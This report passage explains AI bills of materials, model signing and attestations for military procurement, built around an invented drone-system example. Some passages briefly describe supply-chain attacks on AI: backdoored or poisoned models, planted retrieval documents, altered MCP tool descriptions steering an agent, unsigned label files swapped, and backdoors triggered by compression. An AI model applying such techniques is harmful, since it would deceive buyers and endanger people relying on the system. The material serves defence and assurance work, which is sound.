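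Lieutenant Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes a larger package for a narrower purpose. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, wants an AIBOM to accompany every model that one military service passes to another. It would have seven parts:

1. A model card.
2. A data card, which describes the training and test data, the labelling method and known gaps.
3. A record of the training, including its settings, the computers used and intermediate versions of the model.
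4. A list of pre-trained components, with their origins and licences.
5. A list of software dependencies.
6. The results of adversarial security tests, in which testers deliberately attack the model.
7. A statement of the government's intellectual-property rights in each component.

The last two parts go well beyond the other proposals. Courtney's statement of rights would show what DoD obtained under its contract, whereas a licence field shows what the developer permits. Some commercial licences restrict a model to one programme or group of users, so lawyers might have to read the army's contract before the navy could reuse a vision model the army had bought. Courtney expects the statement to reduce the need for such reviews. The list of pre-trained components could reveal models whose licences forbid commercial use, as those of some popular models do.

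The test results would give the receiving service evidence about security that a list of components cannot. They would apply only to the version and the attacks tested. A description of successful attacks would also be useful to an enemy, so this part would need tighter protection than the rest.

| Information | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Friedman and Leiserson | Courtney |
|---|---|---|---|
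| Parent models | Model description and dependency relationship | In the starting list | List of pre-trained components |
| Sources of training data | Dataset provenance | Supplier and creator now; origin and lineage later | Data card |
| Country where data originated | No separate element | Later | No separate part |
| Software | Added to a general SBOM | Requires a full SBOM | List of dependencies |
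| Data sent to outside services | System data flow | No separate field | No separate part |
| Security tests | Security metrics, in any form | Supporting documents | Results of adversarial tests |
| Rights to use the model | Licence | Licence | Licence and the government's contractual rights |

### A record for the drone system

The record below shows how a prime contractor might describe the drone system. The entries are invented, and a real bill would be much longer.

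| Component | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Data flow | Vision model sends detections to the ground station, which sends them to the AI company and receives text |
| Fine-tuned vision model | Producers | Outside developer (original training); subcontractor (fine-tuning) |
| Fine-tuned vision model | Version and hash | Version 1.4; hash of the weight file |
| Fine-tuned vision model | Lineage | Downloaded model, with its repository revision and file hashes |
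| Fine-tuned vision model | Known limitations | Few training images with snow |
| Downloaded vision model | Training data | Unknown: the developer published no description |
| Public aerial dataset | Version and licence | 2024 release; commercial use allowed |
| Public aerial dataset | Country of origin | Unknown: many contributors |
| Survey company's images | Data origin | Withheld by the survey company |
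| Ministry's images | Sensitivity | National security data; identifier and hash only |
| Labels | Supplier | Labelling firm, with a list of the image batches it labelled |
| Inference library | Identifier and version | Package identifier; version 3.2 |
| Accelerator chip | Hardware bill | Unknown: the chip company supplied none |
| Language model | Version | Version in use on 2 November 2026 |
| Language model | Hash | Unknown: the bill's author has no model file |
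| Language model | Training data and lineage | Withheld by the AI company |

As with an ordinary SBOM, the ministry can search the record for a faulty library. It can also check that the delivered weight file is the one listed. If somebody finds a backdoor in the downloaded model, the ministry knows that its own model was built from that one, and its testers can compare the two because the record gives the exact revision. An inspector who finds false labels can retrieve the other batches from the same firm. The record also shows that an outside company receives the drone's detections, which the ministry might have missed when testing the camera.

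The ministry cannot tell from the record whether the original developer trained on poisoned images, or whether the survey company bought pictures from a source the ministry distrusts. If the AI company has changed the language model since 2 November, the ministry also cannot tell which version wrote last Tuesday's report. Any of the entries could be false. Testers can use the entry about snow to decide where to look for mistakes, but not to estimate how often the model will make them.

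Six of the 16 entries are known unknowns, fields that the supplier marks as unavailable instead of leaving out. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group explicitly tells authors to mark missing information as unknown for only four elements: the versions of the tool, the system and the model, and the model's hash. Friedman and Leiserson apply the idea much more widely, especially to provenance. They use "known unknown" both for information the supplier lacks and for information it keeps secret, whereas CISA and its partners now want suppliers to distinguish between the two.

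The distinction helps the ministry decide what to do. The survey company knows where its images came from, so the ministry could offer a confidentiality agreement or ask for a signed statement that none came from certain countries. Friedman and Leiserson suggest such statements where a customer does not need the full details. The subcontractor never had a description of the downloaded model's training data, so the ministry would have to ask the original developer, test the model more thoroughly or choose another one. CISA and its partners want a bill's author who withholds security information to give recipients a way to ask questions. They also say a buyer may treat a bill as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about a component.

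The largest AI companies would probably mark many provenance fields as withheld. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those fields anyway, because visible gaps and customer pressure could make suppliers more open. This seems likely to work only if some buyers reject bills with serious gaps, since suppliers otherwise lose nothing by withholding the information.

### Whether a voluntary list can set a minimum

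Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum standard. The 2021 SBOM document set out the elements its authors considered necessary, while the G7 document describes its elements as "not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson also find some elements too open-ended, including security controls and the model's input and output properties. They also object that the agencies drew up the list without the broad participation from industry and other users that went into the first SBOM baseline.

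The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group presents the elements as guidance on what is reasonable to expect in an SBOM for AI, and says that some industries or countries may need others. Experts from the agencies reached consensus on the elements between August 2025 and February 2026. The working group expects to extend the list as the technology develops. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the publication from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also predicts changes.

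The G7 list is voluntary, but it could still become a minimum if buyers write it into contracts, as they can with the voluntary SBOM baseline from CISA and its partners. According to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, voluntary guidance can become important in practice once contracts, insurance questionnaires or procurement rules incorporate it.

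The open-ended wording is a more serious problem, because it makes it hard for a buyer to tell whether a supplier has met the minimum. Under "security controls", one supplier could write "encryption" and another could attach 40 pages, and both would have completed the element. Almost all of the bills that Erfan and colleagues generated contained a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

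A defence contract that cited the G7 list would therefore have to state which elements the supplier must complete and what counts as an adequate answer. The shorter list reduces this work but does not remove it. For example, its starting group includes data sensitivity, which has no universal set of categories. Friedman and Leiserson warn that uncertainty about the minimum could lead some firms to collect too little and others to spend money on data of little use in managing risk. They want suppliers, buyers and governments to agree on the fields.

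### Parts that change after the supplier writes the list

An AIBOM describes a system as it is when the AIBOM is written. This works well for the drone's vision model, whose weights stay the same until the subcontractor delivers new ones, but less well for the report-writing software, because the AI company can replace the language model behind the API at any time.

CISA and its partners want a new SBOM for every software version, but the prime contractor may not know that a product's language model has changed, and it has no access to the process that produced the model. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) that AIBOM tools must run while developers collect data and create the model. For products built on ChatGPT, a third party may control those stages.

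DoD policy will make bills of materials go out of date faster. Courtney reports that in January 2026 the secretary ordered officials to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers with higher-risk uses consider whether their contracts require prompt updates to the bill of materials when models, datasets or other components change. A prime contractor can meet such a requirement only if the AI company tells it about the changes.

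**Retrieval sources.** If the ministry lets the language model consult intelligence reports, a search program finds relevant passages before each answer and adds them to the model's input. This technique is called retrieval. Friedman and Leiserson include retrieval data among the datasets that an AIBOM should cover, and the G7 system elements cover databases and connections to the web, so the bill can name the collection of reports. However, a hash of the collection becomes outdated as soon as an analyst adds a document, and a planted document could mislead the model even if every listed component is genuine. To investigate a wrong answer, the ministry would need a log of the passages that the search program retrieved.

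**Tools.** The ministry might also let the language model look up maps, request another flight or email its report. A model that chooses such actions and carries them out through other programs, called tools, is an agent. Many agents connect to their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An ordinary SBOM can list a tool server as a software package, but *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because the server also supplies the names and descriptions of its tools, which influence what the agent decides to do. An outside firm that runs the server could change a description, and so the agent's behaviour, without changing the software on the ministry's computers.

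*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would also record the agent's instructions, the initial contents of its memory and the tool servers connected to it. The proposal is conceptual and has no prototype tool for producing such a bill.

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) built a working format that records what an agent may do. Its fields include the agent's level of autonomy (which the G7 agencies left out), the tools and credentials available to it, the actions that need human approval, and the logs that would let investigators reconstruct an incident. They completed records for 13 open-source agents. They also scored types of bill on 16 capabilities relevant to agents, giving their own format 14, an AIBOM 1.5 and an SBOM 1. Since they designed both the format and the comparison, the scores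 mainly confirm that older bills serve another purpose.

A second test is closer to what a ministry would need when a supplier updates an agent. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their records, such as removing an approval step or giving an agent another tool, and their software correctly identified the type of every change. The ministry could compare records in this way to decide which updates to examine more closely, but it would miss any change that the supplier failed to record.

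Some AI systems create agents as they need them. An agent may be authorised to act for a user or another program, may contact outside services, and may shut down when its task is finished. A bill of materials can list the software that creates these agents, but not each agent it will create. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) finds that bills generated only from metadata files miss some components that appear at run time, and describes research tools that monitor the running program instead. Friedman and Leiserson think the methods for managing risks that arise while AI systems are running are too immature to require of every supplier. A ministry that uses short-lived agents would need to log what each one was allowed to do and what it did.

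## File formats and tools that produce the bill

A ministry can search thousands of bills only if suppliers write them in a format its software can read. Most suppliers use SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), which the Linux Foundation maintains, or CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both formats first covered ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Programs called generators write much of the bill automatically, recording names and versions well but doing poorly with anything the developer never wrote down.

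### A model in CycloneDX and in SPDX

CycloneDX lists a model as a component alongside the software libraries and keeps most of the information about it in a single entry. The subcontractor could describe the drone's fine-tuned vision model as follows, using the pattern in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*. The names are invented and the long codes are shortened.

```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
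"name": "vehicle-detector",
"version": "1.4",
"hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." } ],
"pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "open-detector",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/open-detector@3b7e..." } ] },
"modelCard": { "modelParameters": { "datasets": [
    { "ref": "aerial-photos-2024" }, { "ref": "ministry-flights" } ] } }
```

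The "pedigree" field records that the model derives from open-detector and gives the exact revision. The two dataset references point to separate entries in the file. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, also allows a supplier to describe a dataset inside the model's entry, which suits private data that outsiders cannot look up.

SPDX stores the model and each dataset as separate elements and links them with relationships. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the permitted ones, which have names that read as part of a sentence. In simplified notation, the same facts look like this, with a test dataset added:

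```
vehicle-detector 1.4   descendantOf   open-detector
vehicle-detector 1.4   trainedOn      aerial-photos-2024, ministry-flights
vehicle-detector 1.4   testedOn       validation-set
```

Neither "ancestors" nor "descendantOf" records how the supplier changed the parent model. A copy saved in another file format counts as a descendant, and so does a copy retrained to ignore certain trucks. A supplier can record the difference by describing the training as a build step, with the parent's weights and the training images as inputs and the new weights as output. Both formats allow this description but don't require it.

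| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI package | Component of type "machine-learning-model" |
| Dataset | Separate element | Separate component, or a description inside the model's entry |
| Parent model | "descendantOf" relationship | "ancestors" list in the pedigree |
| Training and test data | Two different relationships | One list for both |
| Known limitations | One text field | A list |
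| Licence | One declared and one concluded licence required | Optional |

As for the last row, SPDX's *AI* profile requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for every model. The declared licence is the one found with the model, and the concluded licence is the one the bill's author believes applies. The two differ when an uploader has attached terms that the parent model's licence does not permit, and a careful subcontractor could record both.

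### What conversion loses

A prime contractor that receives bills in both formats will probably want to convert some of them, which can lose information even when every entry was correct. If the contractor converts the SPDX record above to CycloneDX, the validation set and the training images end up in a single list, and the ministry may no longer be able to tell whether the subcontractor tested the model on images it had also used for training.

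Converting from CycloneDX to SPDX causes other problems. CycloneDX can list "few images with snow" and "untested at night" as separate limitations. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that SPDX allows only one limitation field per model, so the converter has to combine them. If the CycloneDX bill gives no licence, the converter has to fill SPDX's two compulsory licence entries with a statement that nothing is known.

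The formats are also changing. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) covers version 1.7. SPDX (2026) released a test version of SPDX 3.1 in January and warned that some features might change before the final release. Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) reports that the number of relationship types rises from 59 to 76, so a converter written for the older version will not recognise some of them.

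No published study appears to have measured how many AI fields survive conversion. There is some evidence from ordinary software, where *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that three generators (gh-sbom, ort and syft) can produce conflicting information about the same project in SPDX and CycloneDX. One reason is that gh-sbom uses different databases for each format. Agreement between gh-sbom and ort on the licences of Java packages was 0 percent in SPDX and 31 percent in CycloneDX. A buyer should therefore keep the supplier's original file, even if the buyer's own software uses a converted copy.

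### One model with several names, one name for several models

To use a bill, a buyer needs to know which model each entry refers to. A machine-readable encoding of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026) gives four examples of an acceptable model identifier: a package URL, an SPDX identifier, a Hugging Face name and a DOI (the kind of permanent code assigned to academic papers). Two suppliers following the same guidance could therefore record the same model under identifiers with nothing in common.

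A package URL is a one-line address for a piece of software. CycloneDX's guide uses the language model Qwen-7B as its main example:

```
pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9...
```

The address consists of the hub, the account, the model and, after the @ sign, the revision. A supplier can add a # sign and a path to pick out a single file. Without the revision, the address leads to whatever the account holder uploaded most recently. The guide's fine-tuning example omits the parent model's revision, so anyone who copies it will produce a lineage that cannot be traced to one set of weights.

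The same weights can have several names because people upload copies to other accounts and hubs, and companies give models internal numbers. A hash can match copies with different names, but only if the files are identical. If a subcontractor converts a model from Pickle to a data-only format, as a security-conscious firm should, the new file will not match any published hash even though the weights are the same.

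A single repository often holds several quantised versions of a model, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The repository Qwen3-8B-GGUF, for example, contains four, each in its own file. A drone maker might test the most precise version on a workstation and install the smallest on the aircraft. A bill that gave only the repository name would be correct for both, even though test results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

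Developers split the weights of large models across files. Qwen-7B has eight weight files, each with its own hash. In the guide's example, the files' revisions differ from one another and from the repository's revision, so two tools could correctly record different revisions for the same file. The subcontractor should therefore list each file's path as well as the repository revision and the hashes.

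The guide lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer of Qwen-7B and Hugging Face as its supplier. Both terms have their ordinary meaning here, but a ministry that searched only the supplier field for Chinese companies would miss the model.

### How a generator works

Suppose the subcontractor runs a generator on the downloaded vision model before fine-tuning it. A typical tool for public models goes through these steps:

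1. The user enters the repository name. The generator asks the hub for the account, revision, download location, licence tag and any datasets that the uploader has tagged.
2. It reads the model card. On Hugging Face this is mostly free text, so the generator looks for recognisable headings or phrases about limitations and safety.
3. It reads the configuration files, which programs need in order to run the model and which are therefore usually accurate. They give the name of the architecture and, for a language model, details of how it splits up text.
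4. It may open the model files. Pitloom, a tool that SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced in October, extracts metadata from several common model formats and from the files that Python developers use to build their software.
5. It puts each value into the matching field of SPDX or CycloneDX and checks the result against the format's rules.

The fine-tuned model has no public page, so the generator has to collect its information from the subcontractor's own systems. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this. It takes the training settings and test scores from MLflow, a program many developers use to log their training runs. It reads the headings and descriptions of datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle without opening the data, and uses a language model to summarise training scripts and documentation. The user ranks the sources for each field,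 and the tool tries the next one if the first lacks the information. The language model can run on the firm's own computers, which matters if the training scripts are secret.

Pepe and colleagues tested the tool on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields it produced. They judged 59 percent error-free and found only minor omissions in another 32 percent. The settings and scores copied from MLflow were consistently correct. The summaries were less reliable because the language model sometimes hallucinated details or lost context in long files. The results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers rated their own tool and had added MLflow to the projects' training scripts themselves.

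The tool often could not fill in the limitations field because the information was not in the code or the documentation. The drone's training scripts would not record that few of the images show snow. Someone at the subcontractor would have to enter that by hand, along with the name of the labelling firm, the origin of the survey company's pictures, the sensitivity of the ministry's footage and the reason for each gap.

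Some of the information in a bill of materials is much easier to record during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype from Ghent University, has the training platform write the bill, so that the bill does not depend only on the word of the firm it describes. If a subcontractor generates the bill a year later to satisfy a new contract, it has to rely on whatever records its engineers happened to keep.

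### How complete the results are

In the largest measurement so far, Erfan and colleagues used OWASP's generator to produce bills for 97,940 models, selected from all 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. The generator also scores each bill out of 100. It awards points in five categories according to the share of fields present, then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3, and none scored above 68.7.

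A score of 54 overstates how complete the bills are, because 20 of the 100 points are for four fields that every valid CycloneDX file contains, such as the name of the format. The average bill earned 19.5 percent of the available points in the model card category, which covers most of what a buyer would want to know about training and limitations. Ten percent of bills included safety risks, and 13.5 percent linked to a research paper.

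Disclosure also varied widely by type of model. Language models made up 84 percent of the sample, and 38 percent of them named a dataset. Among the 1,082 image-classification models, the closest published group to the drone's vision model, 84 percent named a dataset, but only about a fifth gave any technical limitations. Across all types, 49 percent of the bills with both a paper and a dataset listed limitations, compared with 7 percent of those with neither. A subcontractor choosing between two similar models could reasonably prefer the one with a paper.

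Many of the 269 bills with the top score describe quantised copies of well-known models, such as Llama and Qwen, that other people had re-uploaded. The re-uploader can copy a thorough model card along with the weights, and the generator will give full credit for it, so the top score does not identify the most trustworthy models.

These figures depend on what one generator could extract, and they do not cover private models or the documentation of the datasets. A bill passes the dataset test if it names a dataset, even if nobody knows where the data came from.

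There seems to be no published comparison of AIBOM generators. For ordinary software, *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used generators on more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects, comparing their output with each project's lockfile, which records the exact packages the project installs. The generators differed in which dependencies they listed and how fully they described them. Most differences came from consistent design choices, such as what counts as a dependency and how to write its name, so they would recur in every bill from the same tool.

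The outputs of AIBOM generators probably vary more, because their developers have more to decide. One generator might treat the whole repository as the model, while another treats each weight file as a model. One might report the uploader's licence tag, while another looks for the parent model's licence. A ministry comparing bills from two subcontractors could easily mistake a difference between their tools for a difference between their models. Naming one generator and version in the contract would reduce the problem, but every supplier's bill would then miss the same things.

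### A valid bill can be false

A bill is well formed if it follows the rules of its format. Software can check in a fraction of a second that the file opens, the compulsory fields are present and each value is of the right kind. A format checker cannot establish that the bill is true, meaning that the drone contains the components listed and that they have the stated history. If the subcontractor enters the wrong parent model with a correctly written package URL, the file still passes.

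CycloneDX's own guide gives the training approach of Qwen-7B as "supervised", meaning that people supplied the right answers. It defines "self-supervised" training as learning to predict one part of the data from another. Developers normally pretrain language models on web text this way, so "self-supervised" clearly fits Qwen-7B better. Both are permitted values, so a checker would accept either. This error is harmless, but a checker would also accept a false country or a false parent model.

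Omissions are even harder to detect. Generators that use language models add another risk because they can produce false limitations that read as well as real ones.

A buyer can check some entries directly, for example by recomputing the hash of the delivered weight file. Comparing sources can also expose contradictions. Bennet describes a demonstration tool for SPDX that looks for conflicts, such as between the licences given in the source code and on Hugging Face. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence, because they may all have copied the same mistake.

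Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, which the project expected to release in autumn 2026, should make such checks easier to record. Each conclusion comes with its author, the method and tool used, the location of the evidence and a level of confidence. One document can hold both a supplier's view and an independent auditor's, even if they conflict. The ministry could then see that the subcontractor had only asserted the model's parent, while a laboratory had tested that claim.

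### The Trustable AI Bill of Materials

The Trustable AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), a British project that some documents call "Trusted", starts from these claims instead of from the list. Its partners include the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, the British standards body BSI and the University of Oxford, according to *Engineering Trustable AI* (Richards, 2025). Electronic Specifier's *TechWorks AI joins forces on initiative* describes the project as seeded by the UK government and open to other organisations that want to test it.

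UKRI's *TAIBOM*, the public funder's record of the project, describes two problems. The first is how to give an AI system a stable reference, so that people making a claim about it can be sure which system they mean and whether it has changed since. The second is how to make those claims, on matters from bias and security to contractual promises. *TAIBOM* (2025) presents the approach as an extension of the SBOM to systems whose data, models and software are only loosely connected.

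TechWorks' *SBOM and TAIBOM* explains that the method gives each component a cryptographic label and version, records dependencies between components, and attaches signed claims to each one. In the drone project, the labelling firm could sign a claim about how it checked a batch of images, and a test laboratory could sign one about the accuracy of version 1.4 of the vision model. In an ordinary bill, the prime contractor or subcontractor would report both facts on their behalf, and the ministry would have to rely on that firm's word alone.

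Claims can also be added after delivery. If a researcher finds poisoned images in the public aerial dataset, a signed warning attached to the dataset can travel through the recorded links to everyone whose model depends on it. The subcontractor does not have to reissue its bill first. This works only if the subcontractor declared the dataset and labelled its release correctly.

A signed claim can still be wrong, so the ministry has to decide whose claims to accept on which subjects. A laboratory may be trustworthy on accuracy tests but know nothing about where the training images came from. Unlike a plain list, signed claims let the ministry judge each claim separately and know whom to hold responsible if one proves false.

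## Signatures and build records that tie a model to its paperwork

A digital signature lets the receiver of a model check that a named supplier signed exactly the files delivered. It is not evidence that the model is safe, because a supplier can validly sign a model that contains a hidden trigger or was derived from a banned one. Signed records of how the supplier made the model give a buyer more information, but most of them still depend on the supplier's honesty.

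### Four files under one signature

Suppose the subcontractor delivers version 1.4 of the drone's vision model as four files. Two hold the weights. The third holds the configuration, such as the image size the model expects, and the fourth lists the vehicle names that correspond to the numbers the model outputs. The subcontractor's signing program works as follows:

1. It computes a hash of each file.
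2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that identical files always produce an identical manifest.
3. It computes a signature from the manifest and a private key, a secret number that only the subcontractor holds.

The prime contractor uses the subcontractor's public key to check the signature against the manifest. It then hashes its own copies of the four files and compares the results with the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

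| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after one bit changes in the second weight file | Hash after the subcontractor compresses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight file | 4be1... | 4be1... | c07d... |
| Second weight file | 71a9... | e5f0... | 18b3... |
| Configuration | d23c... | d23c... | 6ae2... |
| Vehicle names | 0f96... | 0f96... | 0f96... |

If a single bit of the second weight file changes, its hash will be completely different and the check will fail. The new hash doesn't show the size or cause of the change, so a failing disk and a saboteur would cause the same failure. The saboteur could write the new hash into the manifest, but the signature would no longer match, and nobody can make a valid new one without the private key.

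Some suppliers sign only the weights. In the drone's case, an attacker could then swap "truck" and "civilian car" in the list of vehicle names, and the weights would still pass the signature check. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar attack on language models through unsigned templates. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but developers on open model hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and settings as files that anyone may edit.

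The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification covers the whole package. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS works with any model format because it stores the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends OMS. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says the signing program can also hash the whole manifest, so a bill of materials can identify all four files by a single number. It also advises receivers to check a model twice, after downloading it and again just before loading it. If the prime contractor checked only on delivery, somebody could alter the stored copy without being detected during the months before a drone received it.

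Hashing a small vision model takes no noticeable time, but the largest models exceed a terabyte, and hashing one terabyte takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes current methods, which run on a computer's main processor, as too slow for checking such models at every stage, and proposes using graphics processors instead. OMS already reduces the delay by hashing files separately, so a computer can process several at once.

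### Keys, identities and the public log

With key-based signing, the supplier keeps the same private key for a long time, preferably inside a hardware device. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS tool, explains how to use such devices. Anyone who steals the key can sign harmful models until every receiver stops accepting it.

The receiver also needs a genuine copy of the public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from the same online catalogue as the models. An intruder who controlled the catalogue might be able to replace both the models and the certificate, so a prime contractor would do better to obtain the certificate through a different channel.

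With identity-based signing, the supplier does not have to guard a long-term key. The open-source project Sigstore runs the best-known service. An engineer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a newly created key to the engineer's email address. The certificate expires after about ten minutes. The signing program signs the manifest and discards the key. An automated build process can also sign this way, under its own identity.

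The receiver has to specify which identity it expects. For example, IBM tells users of its Granite models to accept only signatures from one IBM email address. A valid signature from any other address fails the check.

Receivers usually check a signature long after the signing certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the signer signed while it was valid. A timestamp can provide this, as can an entry in Sigstore's transparency log, a public, append-only record of every Sigstore signing event. Suppliers can also use the log to find signatures that their own staff did not make, but only if they check it.

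*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a serious flaw in Sigstore's identity-based signing. Sigstore accepted a defective kind of public key for which one fixed signature matches every message. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker who stole a single login token could keep forging signatures indefinitely with an expired certificate. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw. Receivers that have not updated their checking software may still accept forgeries, and disconnected military networks tend to receive updates late.

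### Signing on classified and disconnected networks

A log entry can reveal who signed a model, when, and from which repository, though it does not contain the model itself. A guide on Sigstore's blog, co-authored by Andrew Block, warns that these details could help attackers or competitors and that nobody can erase them. In the drone project, an adversary who knew the subcontractor's signing identity could count its model releases and notice when they became more frequent.

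A ministry can avoid this by running its own private Sigstore service. The log software has become cheaper and simpler to run, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. However, outsiders cannot spot suspicious entries in a private log, so the ministry has to monitor it itself. According to the guide Block co-wrote, a private service that nobody monitors has no security benefit.

On a disconnected network, the checking program cannot contact the log. The signer can attach proof of the log entry to the signature, as Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* explains, and the receiver can then check that proof offline. The ministry has to carry the model, the signature and the trusted certificates onto the network, and replace the certificates when they change.

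DoD has dealt with these problems for ordinary software. Its Iron Bank repository distributes approved software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. In *Release Signing*, DoD software developer runyontr complained that users could check a container's signature only while downloading it from Iron Bank, and not after storing a copy or moving it to a disconnected network.

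Platform One, the DoD software organisation that runs Iron Bank, then looked into Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing containers. Its undated planning note, *Spike*, says that the organisation preferred a DoD certificate and did not plan to use a public or private transparency log. Iron Bank has since adopted Cosign, and Platform One's *RESEARCH SPIKE* describes checking the signatures with a public key taken from a certificate. When a new version of Cosign changed how it handled the transparency log, the team had to rewrite its instructions for users.

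The same arrangement would probably work for models, since a container can hold a model. It keeps sensitive details out of public view and works offline, but without a log, DoD would find it harder to notice if someone misused its key.

### Compression breaks the link to the signed original

If the signed vision model is too large for the drone's accelerator chip, the subcontractor can compress it by quantising the weights. This changes the hashes of both weight files and the configuration, so the original signature no longer covers the model on the drone. The subcontractor can sign the compressed files too, but the ministry then has only the subcontractor's word that they came from the signed original. A dishonest subcontractor could sign a compressed model containing a backdoor in the same way.

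The ministry could check by compressing the original itself and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders can do this with the most downloaded compressed language models. Of the 200 most popular GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained suitable files, and none of those disclosed everything needed to repeat the compression under known conditions.

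All 198 files lacked a record of how the publisher had built the compression software and what type of processor it ran on. The GGUF format has no field for this information, so the score of zero is partly due to the strictness of the test. Someone willing to guess the missing settings could reproduce at least three of the files.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four Qwen models, the largest with 7 billion weights. They matched only one using the information on the model cards. After adding two missing details, they matched seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on an Arm processor.

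One missing detail was the numerical precision the publisher had used to store each part of the model, which the short label in the file name did not include. The other was a setting that lets the processor multiply and add in a single operation, which slightly changes how the result is rounded. In a separate test, switching this setting off produced identical files on both types of processor. It worsened the model's score at predicting text by 0.06 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

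Only an exact match is reliable. If legitimate copies can differ slightly, the ministry has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai found that random changes to up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could pass as normal variation, and more if the ministry allows for a wider range of computers. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit.

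The drone's vision model would probably need different compression software, so these results may not carry over directly. Still, the ministry could require the subcontractor to record and sign the software version, the build settings and the precision of each part of the model. The subcontractor should also hand over any calibration file, which holds measurements that guide the compression. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same model and text, none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly, and compressing the model with their version changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights.

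An exact match shows that the subcontractor compressed the model honestly, but the original may already have been malicious. An attacker can even design a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after honest compression. The ministry therefore needs to test the compressed version that will fly.

### Signed statements about how a supplier made the model

An attestation can record more than a file's hash. CoSAI describes attestations about how a supplier made a model and from what inputs, and attestations about a model's properties, such as a test score.

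Two frameworks from ordinary software provide the structure. in-toto is a standard way of writing signed statements about individual steps in making a product. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what to record about a build. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists the contents of an SLSA record as the finished product, the system that built it, the build instructions, the settings and the dependencies. For the drone's vision model, the statements might look like this:

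| Step | What the statement records | Who signs | What a dishonest signer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Hashes of the parent model, images, labels, training program and resulting weights; training settings | Subcontractor, or its training platform | Train on extra images and leave them out |
| Compression | Hashes of the original and compressed files; software version, build and settings; calibration file | Subcontractor | Compress a different model and name the signed one |
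| Accuracy test | Hashes of the compressed model and test images; score | Test laboratory | Report a score from a test it never ran |

The ministry can check the statements against each other. The hash of the weights at the end of fine-tuning should match the hash of the input to compression, and the laboratory should have tested the same compressed file that the subcontractor delivered. A mismatch shows that a step is missing or that somebody replaced a file between steps. CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter it before release.

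The reliability of a signed record also depends on who controls the signing key. If an engineer writes the fine-tuning record by hand and signs it, it is no more reliable than a letter from that engineer. If the training platform writes the record, as in the Ghent University prototype, and signs it automatically, the engineer cannot edit it afterwards, but the subcontractor's administrators may still be able to interfere with the platform.

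The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a software company that publishes YOLO vision models, shows both the value and the limits of such records. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that the first malicious versions carried valid attestations, which accurately recorded that they came from the company's own release process. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen access token, and these had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two groups apart.

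CoSAI expects receivers to trust a signer less after a false statement. This gives a supplier that wants repeat business a reason to be honest. It offers little protection against an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, who may need to lie only once.

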